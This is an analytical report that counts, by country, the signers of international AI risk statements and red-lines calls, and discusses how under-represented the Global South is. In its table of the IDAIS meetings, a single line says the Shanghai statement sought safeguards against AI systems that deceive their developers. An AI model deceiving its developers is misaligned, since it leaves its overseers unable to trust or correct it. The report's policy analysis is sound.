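# Where the signers of international AI risk statements and red lines calls come from

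## What the statements are and how a signer's country is counted

Since 2023, scientists, company executives, politicians, campaign groups and governments have signed public statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the statements only warn. Others ask governments to agree on AI red lines, meaning uses or behaviors of AI that the world would prohibit under all circumstances. A common example is letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Much of a statement's persuasive force comes from who signed it. An organizer who cites hundreds of professors and a few former presidents is claiming that the concern is widespread, and how widespread it is depends partly on where the signers come from. Most of the published lists give signers' names and jobs but not their countries.

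Here, a signer is any person, organization or government whose name appears on a statement. Who can sign varies considerably between kinds of statement.

The shortest text is the *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It is a single sentence that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains very little to object to, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The list had about 690 names in October 2024.

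Scientists' consensus statements have long texts and few signers. The main series comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), small meetings where senior researchers spend two or three days drafting a text and then sign it. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signers for the first meeting, near Oxford, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. A fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced the declaration described in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, treats such texts as "Track 2" diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks that feed into the official ones.

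The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, without settling what those red lines should be. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. The call's public form is only for people and organizations "of significant standing or achievement", and the organizers review each submission before publishing it.

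Petitions have no such requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which anyone could sign, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on building AI that far outperforms humans until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. The institute's websites give signature counts for the second petition that differ by a factor of nearly two, possibly only because the counts are from different dates.

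Governments sign some of these statements. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the California research institute MIRI, thirty countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China. Some summit texts have no obvious signers. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says a November 2026 summit in Barbados issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, but gives no list of states.

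| Kind | Case | Date | Organizer | Signers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning | Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | 690 people |
| Scientists' consensus statements | Five International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 to April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, with local hosts | 19 to 32 people at each of the first four |
| Call for red lines | Global Call for AI Red Lines | 22 September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI | over 300 people and over 90 organizations |
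| Public petition | Pause Giant AI Experiments | 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 people |
| Public petition | Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 71,390 or 134,015 people |
| Government declaration | Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | UK government | 30 governments |
| Government declaration | Bridgetown Call to Action | November 2026 | Summit in Barbados | no number reported |

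The kinds of statement overlap, since the scientists who met in Beijing also recommended red lines, and new statements keep appearing. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement with more than 1,300 signers who develop frontier AI or run companies. Such a list will lean toward the few countries with frontier AI companies, whatever its organizers intend.

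The charge to test is that these statements are the projects of a Western and Chinese elite that claims to speak for the world. Counting signers by country tests only the geographic part of that charge, because a list could draw a third of its signers from Africa and still consist entirely of ministers and Google managers. The only evidence of rank is the posts listed beside the names. A count also can't show that the people who are missing would have disagreed. It can show how lopsided the lists are and whether the imbalance remains under different counting rules.

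### From a name to a country

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes verifying signers by email or personal contact, and the Future of Life Institute combines email checks with spam filters, duplicate filters and a human reviewer. These checks help establish that a real person meant to sign, but not where that person lives or which passport they hold. Organizers could easily ask. The form for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, an online pledge that the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver to lawmakers, has a menu of countries. For the older lists, anyone counting countries has to infer them from signers' jobs.

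By default, this report counts signers by country of affiliation, the country of the institution printed beside the signer's name. Any reader with the list can repeat this count. The alternative is country of origin, where the signer was born or holds citizenship. Origin is arguably closer to what people mean when they ask where someone is from, but it is hard to establish for several hundred people. Biographies exist for the famous signers, but guessing the origin of the rest from their surnames would wrongly count many Americans as Chinese or Indian.

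It still needs help in six situations.

When a signer has several current posts, the first one listed determines the country. The Global Call lists two for Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize: professor of practice at Columbia University, then co-founder and head of Rappler, a news site in the Philippines. Ressa therefore counts as a signer from the United States, which is a little odd because she is known for Rappler. To account for such cases, this report gives a range for each region. The low figure counts first posts only, and the high figure adds anyone with another current post there.

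A signer who works for a multinational company counts for the place named in their job title or, if the title names none, for the country where the company has its headquarters. Jason Hickey signed the 2023 statement as head of Google Research in Accra and counts for Ghana. James Manyika signed it as a senior vice president of Google-Alphabet and counts for the United States, although Manyika is Zimbabwean by origin. Marcelo Camara, a security adviser for Latin America at Microsoft, has a title that names a region but not a country. Alvin Wang Graylin signed as China president of HTC, a Taiwanese company, and counts for China, though a rule based only on headquarters would count Graylin for Taiwan.

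*UN bodies and embassies.* Posts at international organizations are not assigned a country, because going by address would count everyone at UN headquarters for the United States. The signer's next listed post determines the country instead. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the UN and an associate fellow at Cambridge, counts for the United Kingdom. The same rule applies to The Elders, the group of former leaders whose chair, Juan Manuel Santos, signed the Global Call. He counts for Colombia as its former president. Diplomats count for the state that employs them, so Eugenio Vargas Garcia, who worked at Brazil's consulate in San Francisco, counts for Brazil.

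A former official is counted by past office only when no current post supplies a country. Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru whose other listed role is a UNESCO chair, counts for Peru. Luis Videgaray, a former Mexican minister, does not count for Mexico, because the 2023 list first gives a current job as senior lecturer at MIT.

*Duplicates.* Each name counts once per statement, even if it is listed twice, as the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication is among the organizations behind the Global Call. People and organizations need separate tallies because some organizations signed alongside their leaders, as Nigeria's Paradigm Initiative and its head did. Adding the totals for different statements together would be a worse mistake, because it would count some people many times. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in China, for example, signed the 2023 statement, the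 Global Call and several of the scientists' texts. Repeats can be hard to spot when name order varies, as with Yi Zeng, who appears on another list as Zeng Yi.

Some signers list no institution. The singer Grimes signed the 2023 statement as "Musician / Artist", and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, appears in the scientists' lists with no post. Their country comes from the public record where that leaves no real doubt (Canada for Grimes, China for Fu). Anyone still unplaced stays in the total as unknown, so that a region's share does not rise merely because some signers were hard to identify.

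Here is what the choice of rule does to the four hardest names.

| Signer | Headquarters of first institution | Default rule | Any current post | Country of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Ressa | United States | United States | United States or Philippines | Philippines (also a US citizen) |
| Luis Videgaray | United States | United States | United States | Mexico |
| James Manyika | United States | United States | United States | Zimbabwe |
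| Jason Hickey | United States | Ghana | Ghana | probably United States |
| From the Global South | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Hickey's origin is inferred from an earlier career at American institutions. Even with that uncertainty, the bottom row ranges from none to three for the same signers. The rules also count different people. Of the four, the default rule places only Hickey in the Global South, while the origin rule places the other three there and probably excludes Hickey. The default rule's answer is more useful for finding out whether people working in Africa took part in a statement, and the origin rule's for finding out whether the signers include people shaped by life in a poorer country.

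A handful of such cases changes a country's share by less than a percentage point in a list of 690 signers, but a single case changes it by five points in a scientists' statement with 20. Headline signers, whom organizers name at the top of the page or in the press release, are also few, and they are the most likely to have left one country for a prominent post in another.

### What "Global South" covers

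The Global South here means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the developing countries of Asia and the Middle East. China always has its own line, as does each of the borderline places: Turkey, Russia, the Gulf states, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Georgia. The remaining group is Europe, North America, Japan, Israel, Australia and New Zealand, which "Western" describes only loosely.

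There is no official list of Global South countries, and the term does not strictly follow geography. It usually includes India and Mexico, which are north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. Most people who use the term mean some mixture of lower income, a colonial past and a weak position in international institutions, but a country can have some of these traits without the others. Singapore and Qatar are richer than most of Europe, yet both belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Turkey has a much lower average income than Western Europe, but it has never been a member of that bloc and belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

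China's classification matters most. Its government describes the country as a developing one and as part of the Global South, and the developing countries' bloc at the UN signs its statements as "the Group of 77 and China". But China also has leading AI companies and laboratories, which is why the charge is about a Western and Chinese elite. Counting Chinese signers as part of the Global South would therefore answer the charge by definition rather than with evidence.

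Suppose a statement has 200 signers: 130 from the Western group, 40 from China, 6 from Turkey and 24 from the rest of the Global South.

| Who counts as the Global South | Signers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither China nor Turkey | 24 | 12% |
| Turkey added | 30 | 15% |
| China added | 64 | 32% |
| Both added | 70 | 35% |

More than a third of these signers come from the Global South if China and Turkey are counted as part of it, and about an eighth do if they are not. Including Turkey adds three percentage points and including China adds twenty. The share also depends on whether Chinese signers are kept in the total. If they are left out, the 24 signers who make up the lower figure are 15% of the remaining 160.

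The two choices also interact. Two of the Global Call's most prominent signers are Turkish by origin, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By affiliation, Acemoğlu counts for the United States, through MIT, and Üzümcü for the United Kingdom, through a London think tank. Moving Turkey into the Global South changes how they are classified only if the count also switches to origin.

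### Measuring over- and under-representation

A share means little without something to compare it with. The representation ratio supplies the comparison:

representation ratio = region's share of signers ÷ region's share of a comparison group

A ratio of 1 means the region has as many signers as expected from its size in the comparison group. A higher ratio means it has more signers than expected, and a lower ratio means it has fewer.

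If a hypothetical region supplies 20 of 200 signers, its share is 10%. If half the world's people live there, its ratio against world population is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2, a fifth of the proportional number. If the region also has 5% of the world's AI researchers, the same 20 signers give it a ratio against researchers of 10 ÷ 5 = 2, twice the proportional number.

If a statement is presented as the view of AI experts, the number of AI researchers in each country is a reasonable basis for comparison, and a low ratio of signers to researchers suggests that the organizers missed people they could have found. If the statement is presented as speaking for humanity, population is a better basis. Critics who call a list elitist mostly object to the second claim. Defending the list by its ratio of signers to researchers partly concedes their point, because research jobs are concentrated in a few rich countries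 and China.

The ratio is unstable for short lists. If a region has a quarter of the comparison group, a statement with 20 signers would have 5 from there if signers were spread proportionally. One signer from the region gives a ratio of 0.2 and two give 0.4, so one more accepted invitation doubles the ratio. For the scientists' statements, the number of signers from each region is less misleading than the ratio.

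## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

In its statement of 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety asked only that the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of using a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted something that experts could sign even if they disagreed about which dangers matter most and what to do about them. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that Hendrycks thought a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that company heads also liked the sentence because it played up the power of their technology without committing them to anything.

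The statement is a single sentence with no policy details, so a researcher in Lagos who did not sign can't have been objecting to one. Perhaps the request never reached them, or the organizers did not consider them prominent enough to list. They may also have rejected the premise that extinction deserves this much attention, as many people did in 2023. Meyer quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about the harm companies were already doing, and the organizers of the 2025 Global Call later left out the word "extinction". The names alone don't show which explanation is right, but the way the organizers recruited signers makes it plausible that the request never reached the researcher.

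According to Roose, the statement went first to a few high-profile experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached several major AI companies, where some staff signed. Circulating a statement this way is effective for recruiting Turing Award winners but unlikely to reach a computer science department in Nairobi.

People could also submit their names through a form on the Center for AI Safety page. The form had fields for name, work email address, job title, affiliation and whether the person was an AI scientist, but not for country. Anyone could fill it in and confirm by email, but the organizers published only names they considered notable enough. The list therefore includes both people the organizers approached and people who came to them, without marking which are which.

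### The full list by country

The fullest available copy of the Center for AI Safety list dates from October 2024 and has 689 names. It ends with a "Show More" button, so it may be incomplete. A printout of the page from the same year ends with the same button after only about 190 names, which suggests that the button reveals names already in the October copy and that little is missing. But the button could also have loaded names that the copy lacks.

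The table below sorts the 689 signers by the institution listed beside each name. The American figure could easily be off by about five, because some small companies and nonprofits are hard to locate.

| Country or group | Signers | Share of 689 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 50.4% |
| United Kingdom | 130 | 18.9% |
| Canada | 40 | 5.8% |
| Rest of Europe | 98 | 14.2% |
| Japan, Israel, Australia, New Zealand | 19 | 2.8% |
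| Global South | 27 | 3.9% |
| Mainland China | 8 | 1.2% |
| Borderline places | 17 | 2.5% |
| Unplaced | 3 | 0.4% |

Three countries supply three-quarters of the names. The split between the top two, the United States and the United Kingdom, depends heavily on how Google DeepMind's staff are counted. About 63 signers give DeepMind as their employer, and they count toward the British share because the company has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American and some of its staff work in California. Counting them all toward the American share instead would raise it to 60% and lower the British share to 10%. The two countries' combined share would stay at 69%.

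These numbers reflect how signers were recruited. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about 105 signers, or 15% of the list. DeepMind alone has more than twice as many signers as the entire Global South. Africa has six signers and India has three. Signers from universities are clustered too. Fifteen signers list a post at the University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor, as their first affiliation.

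China accounts for only eight signers. Six work at universities, research institutes or a nonprofit: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan at Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Jianyi Zhang at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Hengjin Cai at Wuhan University, and Brian Tse at Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing. The other two are Hongyi Zhang of ByteDance and Alvin Wang Graylin, HTC's China president. The count excludes Hongwei Qin of SenseTime because the company has its headquarters in Hong Kong.

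The dispute over whether China belongs to the Global South barely affects this list, because only eight signers are in China. Including them raises the Southern share from 3.9% to 5.1%. The borderline places have 17 more signers: six in South Korea, four in Hong Kong, three in Russia, two in Taiwan and one each in Singapore and Georgia. Turkey and the Gulf states have none. With China and every borderline place included, the share is still only 7.5%.

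Relative to population, the Global South and China are about equally underrepresented. The Global South, as defined here, has roughly five billion of the world's eight billion people and a representation ratio of about 0.06. China has 1.4 billion people and a ratio of about 0.07. The ratio for the United States is about 12. The full list therefore gives little support for including "Chinese" in the phrase "Western and Chinese elite". The signers are mainly American, with a large British contingent, much of it from one company.

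### The signers from the Global South

The 27 signers work in 13 countries, except for one whose job title gives only a region.

| Country | Signers | Names and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7 | Alexandre Xavier Falcão (University of Campinas), Ivan Rizzo Guilherme (São Paulo State University), Olavo Amaral (Federal University of Rio de Janeiro), Telma Johnson (Federal University of Juiz de Fora), Eugenio Vargas Garcia (diplomat), Andre Fernando De Almeida (head of Dom Rock), Thuan Pham (board of Nubank) |
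| South Africa | 4 | Tulio de Oliveira (Stellenbosch), Benjamin Rosman (Witwatersrand), Vernon Louw (Cape Town), Amanda du Preez (Pretoria) |
| India | 3 | Hema Murthy (Indian Institute of Technology Madras, retired), Shrisha Rao (IIIT Bangalore), Alakh Pandey (head of Physics Wallah) |
| Colombia | 2 | Fabio González (National University of Colombia), Carlos José Giraldo Jaramillo (University of Antioquia) |
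| Philippines | 2 | Raymund Sison (De La Salle University), Alexander Flor (University of the Philippines) |
| Bangladesh | 1 | Norman Swazo (North South University) |
| Chile | 1 | Guillermo Cabrera-Vives (University of Concepción) |
| Ghana | 1 | Jason Hickey (Google Research) |
| Mexico | 1 | Alejandro Molina-García (Universidad Montrer) |
| Nepal | 1 | Baburam Bhattarai (former prime minister) |
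| Pakistan | 1 | Syed Shameem Ejaz (Institute of Business Management) |
| Uganda | 1 | Hugh Cameron (Makerere University, visiting) |
| Vietnam | 1 | Van Hoai Tran (Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology) |
| Latin America, country not given | 1 | Marcelo Camara (Microsoft) |

A few of these are debatable. Pham is best known as Uber's former technology chief and counts for Brazil only because the one current post listed beside the name is a seat on the board of Nubank, a Brazilian bank. Vargas Garcia represented Brazil from an office in San Francisco. Leaving out Pham, Vargas Garcia and Camara gives 24. Two other signers could be added. Karim Beguir runs InstaDeep, an AI company that started in Tunis and now has its headquarters in London, and Sanjiv Rai founded Genic AI, a company whose location is unclear but may be India. Including both gives 29. The share therefore ranges from 3.5%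 (24 signers) to 4.2% (29 signers) of the list, and it stays close to 4% under any reasonable treatment of individual cases.

Counting by origin would change more. It would add, for example, James Manyika of Google, Luis Videgaray of MIT, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Mexican-born president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. All three either built the careers they are known for at American institutions or companies, or moved to one afterwards.

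Latin America does best, with 12 signers against nine for developing Asia, which has several times as many people. Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Argentina have none. Neither does any Arab country, unless Beguir counts for Tunisia. (The actor Ramy Youssef appears with the affiliation "Cairo Cowboy", but that is an American production company.)

Twenty of the 27 hold or have retired from university posts. They are not all AI specialists, and the center labels only 10 of the 27 "AI Scientists". Louw heads clinical hematology at Cape Town, du Preez teaches in a school of the arts, Swazo is a philosopher and Ejaz a psychologist. The Southern signers are not unusual in this, since the rest of the list also includes many non-specialists, such as physicists, historians and a professor of art in Ohio. But very few AI researchers working in the Global South signed the statement. The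 ten are eight academics, a Google manager and the head of a company.

Bhattarai is the only former head of government from the Global South among the signers. He trained as an architect and was a leader of Nepal's Maoist insurgency before becoming prime minister in 2011. No serving minister from the Global South signed, and no signer is listed with a large civil society organization from there. Pandey, whose company offers online tutoring to Indian students, probably has the largest following of the group.

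On 31 May 2023, a day after its launch, the Center for AI Safety list had about 376 names. Seventeen of them (4.5%) were from the Global South, all academics. Over the next 16 months the list grew by more than 300 names, but only ten of these were from the Global South, seven of them from outside universities. The later signers included Bhattarai, Hickey, Pandey and others in more senior or commercial posts, while the Southern share fell slightly. These figures give no evidence that the organizers tried to broaden the list geographically after the launch.

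### How the order of names changes the picture

In January 2026, the Center for AI Safety's page for the statement displayed 50 of the 689 signers, and their geographic distribution differed considerably from that of the full list.

| Country or group | First 50 names, January 2026 | Full list, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 (62%) | 347 (50%) |
| United Kingdom | 7 (14%) | 130 (19%) |
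| Canada | 3 (6%) | 40 (6%) |
| Mainland China | 5 (10%) | 8 (1%) |
| Global South | 0 | 27 (4%) |
| Borderline places | 2 (4%) | 17 (2%) |
| Everywhere else, and unplaced | 2 (4%) | 120 (17%) |

Signers from the Global South outnumber those from China by more than three to one in the full list, but the first 50 names include five from China and none from the Global South. Someone who reads only those names will overestimate China's share of signers, which is about one in 90 overall, and conclude that nobody from Africa, Latin America or South Asia signed.

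Bhattarai misses the first 50 names in the January 2026 version by one place. In the October 2024 copy he is number 50, straight after the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The 2026 version starts with the same 49 names but puts Hendrycks fiftieth, which removes the only Southern signer from the first 50. The 2024 copy also has Hendrycks as the last name before the button, so the center may simply like to end the visible part of the list with its own director.

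The rest of the Southern names are much further down. Pham is 98th, Hickey is 251st, and the median position for the 27 is 558th. The median for the eight Chinese signers is between 18th and 19th. Eighteen of the 27 Southern signers are among the last 200 names, making up 9% of that group. If the "Show More" button did hide another hundred names, and the same proportion of them were Southern, the Southern share of the whole list would rise to about 4.6%.

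Fame explains only part of the order. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the three AI companies come first. But Graylin and Jianyi Zhang were not on the list the day after the launch, and the center later added them at 18th and 19th rather than at the end, next to Yi Zeng, Xianyuan Zhan and Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. This puts a little-known professor in Beijing ahead of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The organizers probably wanted to show early in the list that concern about extinction extended to America's main rivals, which makes sense for a statement that compares AI with nuclear war.

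They did not do the same for the Global South, although they had suitable signers. De Oliveira led the South African team that announced the discovery of the omicron variant of the coronavirus in 2021. The statement puts AI alongside pandemics, and few signers of any nationality have better credentials on pandemics than he does. He is listed 330th, while Stephen Luby, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, is 58th.

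### What the organizer and others have reported about countries

In its press release for the launch, the Center for AI Safety described the breadth of its coalition mainly by profession. It announced a "historic coalition" of AI experts together with philosophers, lawyers, economists, physicists and specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. It named 15 notable signers, all of whom worked in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada except Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The only group it identified by region was "AI professors from Chinese universities", whom it did not name. It cited a poll of Americans as evidence of public concern.

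Outside attention to the signers' nationality also focused on China. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signers and highlighted Ya-Qin Zhang, Xianyuan Zhan and Yi Zeng. Tse was also on the list by then, but as the head of an organization rather than a researcher. The article is the closest thing to a published count by country from outside the center, though it covers only China.

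The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the presence of senior Chinese figures among the signers, and at the Bletchley Park summit later that year, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. It treats the two events together, so the statement's separate effect is hard to judge. Still, if the argument is right, a few well-placed signers had far more influence than their 1% share of the list would suggest, and the organizers had a practical reason to display their names prominently.

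The Center for AI Safety made one explicit claim of geographic breadth. A week after the launch, its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* said the international community was "well represented", with signers from more than two dozen countries. It named eight: China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Brazil, the Philippines, South Korea and Japan.

The number of countries is correct and even understated, since the list from 31 May covers about 40. "Well represented" is harder to defend, because the eight countries in the newsletter are home to nearly half of humanity but had 23 of the roughly 376 names, or 6%. Japan had seven of the 23, and India, Pakistan and Russia had one each. A country is counted once whether it has one signer or a hundred, and about 17 of the 40 countries on that early list had exactly one.

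## Joint statements by Western and Chinese scientists

Eight of the 689 people on the Center for AI Safety's list work in mainland China, compared with 13 of the 24 signers of a statement on AI red lines signed in Beijing in March 2024. The Beijing statement came from the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The label "Western and Chinese" suits the IDAIS statements as well as any, and the organizers use it in the headline of their Venice statement.

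Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting, joined by Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, has been the main host since the second meeting. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

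The obvious precedent is Pugwash, the conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes the comparison and credits Pugwash with influencing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among other agreements. (Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so it is not a neutral judge of whether IDAIS belongs in that company.)

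| Meeting | Date | Hosts | Main requests in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines and a system for enforcing them |
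| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safeguards against AI systems that deceive their developers, red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

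The organizers' page dates the first meeting to 31 October 2023, but that is when they published the statement. The earlier dates come from the ITU.

### Signers by country

The counts below use the signer lists published by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Those lists show some signers' later jobs, so the Ditchley column instead uses the affiliations in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

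| Country or group | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4 (21%) | 13 (54%) | 11 (35%) | 15 (47%) |
| United States and Canada | 9 (47%) | 8 (33%) | 14 (45%) | 14 (44%) |
| Europe | 5 (26%) | 2 (8%) | 4 (13%) | 3 (9%) |
| Global South | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 (4%) | 2 (6%) | 0 |
| Unplaced | 1 (5%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

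From 2023 to 2025, no signer of these four statements worked in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Tsinghua University names the four founders, two from China and two from North America, as signers of the London declaration.

The doubtful cases don't affect the zero counts. The unplaced signer, Karine Perset, works at the OECD, an international organization. Three signers with no listed post, Benjamin Prud'homme, Dan Baer and Maria Eitel, are counted under North America based on their public careers. FAR.AI's directory of signers for the International Dialogues on AI Safety adds Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song of Berkeley to the Venice list used here, which would make the Chinese share there 12 of 33. Counting signers by origin would add at least one person from the Global South, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who signed in Venice.

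Many people signed more than once, so the 106 signatures come from 58 people. Twenty-five of the 58 work in China. Six people signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave and the Safe AI Forum's head Fynn Heide.

China's share of signers is highest at the two meetings held in China, partly because the local hosts signed. Three of the Beijing signers led or had led the Beijing Academy of AI, and five of the Shanghai signers worked at one of the two Shanghai hosts. But hosting can't explain everything, since nobody from an Italian institution signed in Venice.

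Some rich countries also have no signers, including Japan, South Korea, Israel, Australia and the Gulf states. Singapore is the only Asian country besides China with any signers. They are Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads its AI safety institute, and Ong Chen Hui, an official at its media and technology regulator. Neither signed in Shanghai. Of the 11 people who signed for the first time there, eight worked in China and three in the United States or Britain.

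The Western signers are mostly professors and nonprofit staff, a different group from those who dominated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Among staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, only Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed any of these four texts. The Chinese signers are closer to companies and the state. They include people from the AI developers Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, and two from a government research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

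### The case for starting with the leading AI powers

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide 2023), a guide for organizers of such meetings, gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind this membership. Guest and Aird worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Heide is the same Fynn Heide mentioned earlier. The guide came out on the day of the Ditchley statement. It offers general advice, not an official explanation of the IDAIS guest list, but it is probably a good indication of what the organizers were thinking.

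They give two reasons for requiring participants from American and Chinese institutions. The two countries are among the leaders in building powerful, and therefore potentially dangerous, AI. Their relationship is also very strained, so their experts are unlikely to cooperate on safety unless somebody arranges it, whereas Canadian and British researchers, for example, will talk to each other anyway.

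An American company may skip an expensive precaution because it assumes its Chinese rivals will skip it too, and the Chinese companies may reason the same way. Guest and colleagues suggest that publishing a summary of a meeting could weaken this assumption by making it common knowledge that experts in both countries are worried. A signature from a scientist in Nairobi would do little to change what American and Chinese companies expect of each other. If Kenya and Brazil accepted a ban on some dangerous kind of AI system and the United States and China did not, the ban would bind almost nobody who can currently build one.

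Others in the same circle describe this as a duty of the leading countries. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper on what unofficial American and Chinese experts can safely discuss, states that leadership in AI gives the two countries a special responsibility for reducing the risks. Bengio said after the Beijing meeting that "the leading countries in AI need to collaborate" (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). The London signers said that "leading AI jurisdictions", above all the United States and China, have a particular responsibility for coordination (full text in Tsinghua University, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

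None of them argues that other countries must wait until Washington and Beijing have finished. The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes making a country's access to global markets depend on whether an international audit finds that its domestic AI regulations meet global standards. This could make an agreement among a few powerful countries effective almost everywhere, but a country with no part in setting the standards could lose trade for failing to meet them.

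The format also favors a small, stable group. Guest and colleagues recommend building trust between participants and note that repeated meetings between the same people help. Two-thirds of the Shanghai signers had signed an earlier statement. Every returning signer takes a place that could have gone to someone new, which is a drawback if one aim is to widen the group.

### The objection from countries that bear the risk

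One objection to the joint statements is that most people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe live in countries that build none of the systems and have no participants in the dialogues. IDAIS's own texts provide much of the evidence for this objection. The Ditchley signers warned of an existential risk to humanity as a whole, and the London signers wanted particular attention for regions with weak defenses against biological attack. Many of those regions are in the Global South, which has no signers on the first four statements.

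IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice text, describes AI safety as a public good, which is something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. The organizers argue that if AI safety is a public good, the countries able to provide it should get started. But deciding how much safety to provide, and how much of AI's benefits to give up for it, affects everyone. A country that badly needs cheap AI for its clinics might choose differently from one that already has enough doctors.

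Membership may also influence which dangers get onto the agenda. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration published in March and signed jointly with AI researchers and others, calls for AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects and for a more inclusive global dialogue. It lists mass surveillance and the water that data centers use in dry regions among the harms. None of the five red lines agreed in Beijing covers either one. The declaration's signers include Maria Ressa of the Philippines and the former presidents of Colombia and Mongolia. Bengio and Russell also signed, so it is hardly an attack on IDAIS, but they endorsed a wider range of concerns when they signed with a more varied group.

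Part of the difference is deliberate. Guest and colleagues recommend a narrow focus on catastrophic risks because a meeting of a few days could cover every harm from AI only superficially. They also expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American ones, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say. So surveillance would be an awkward subject at such a meeting, whoever else attended.

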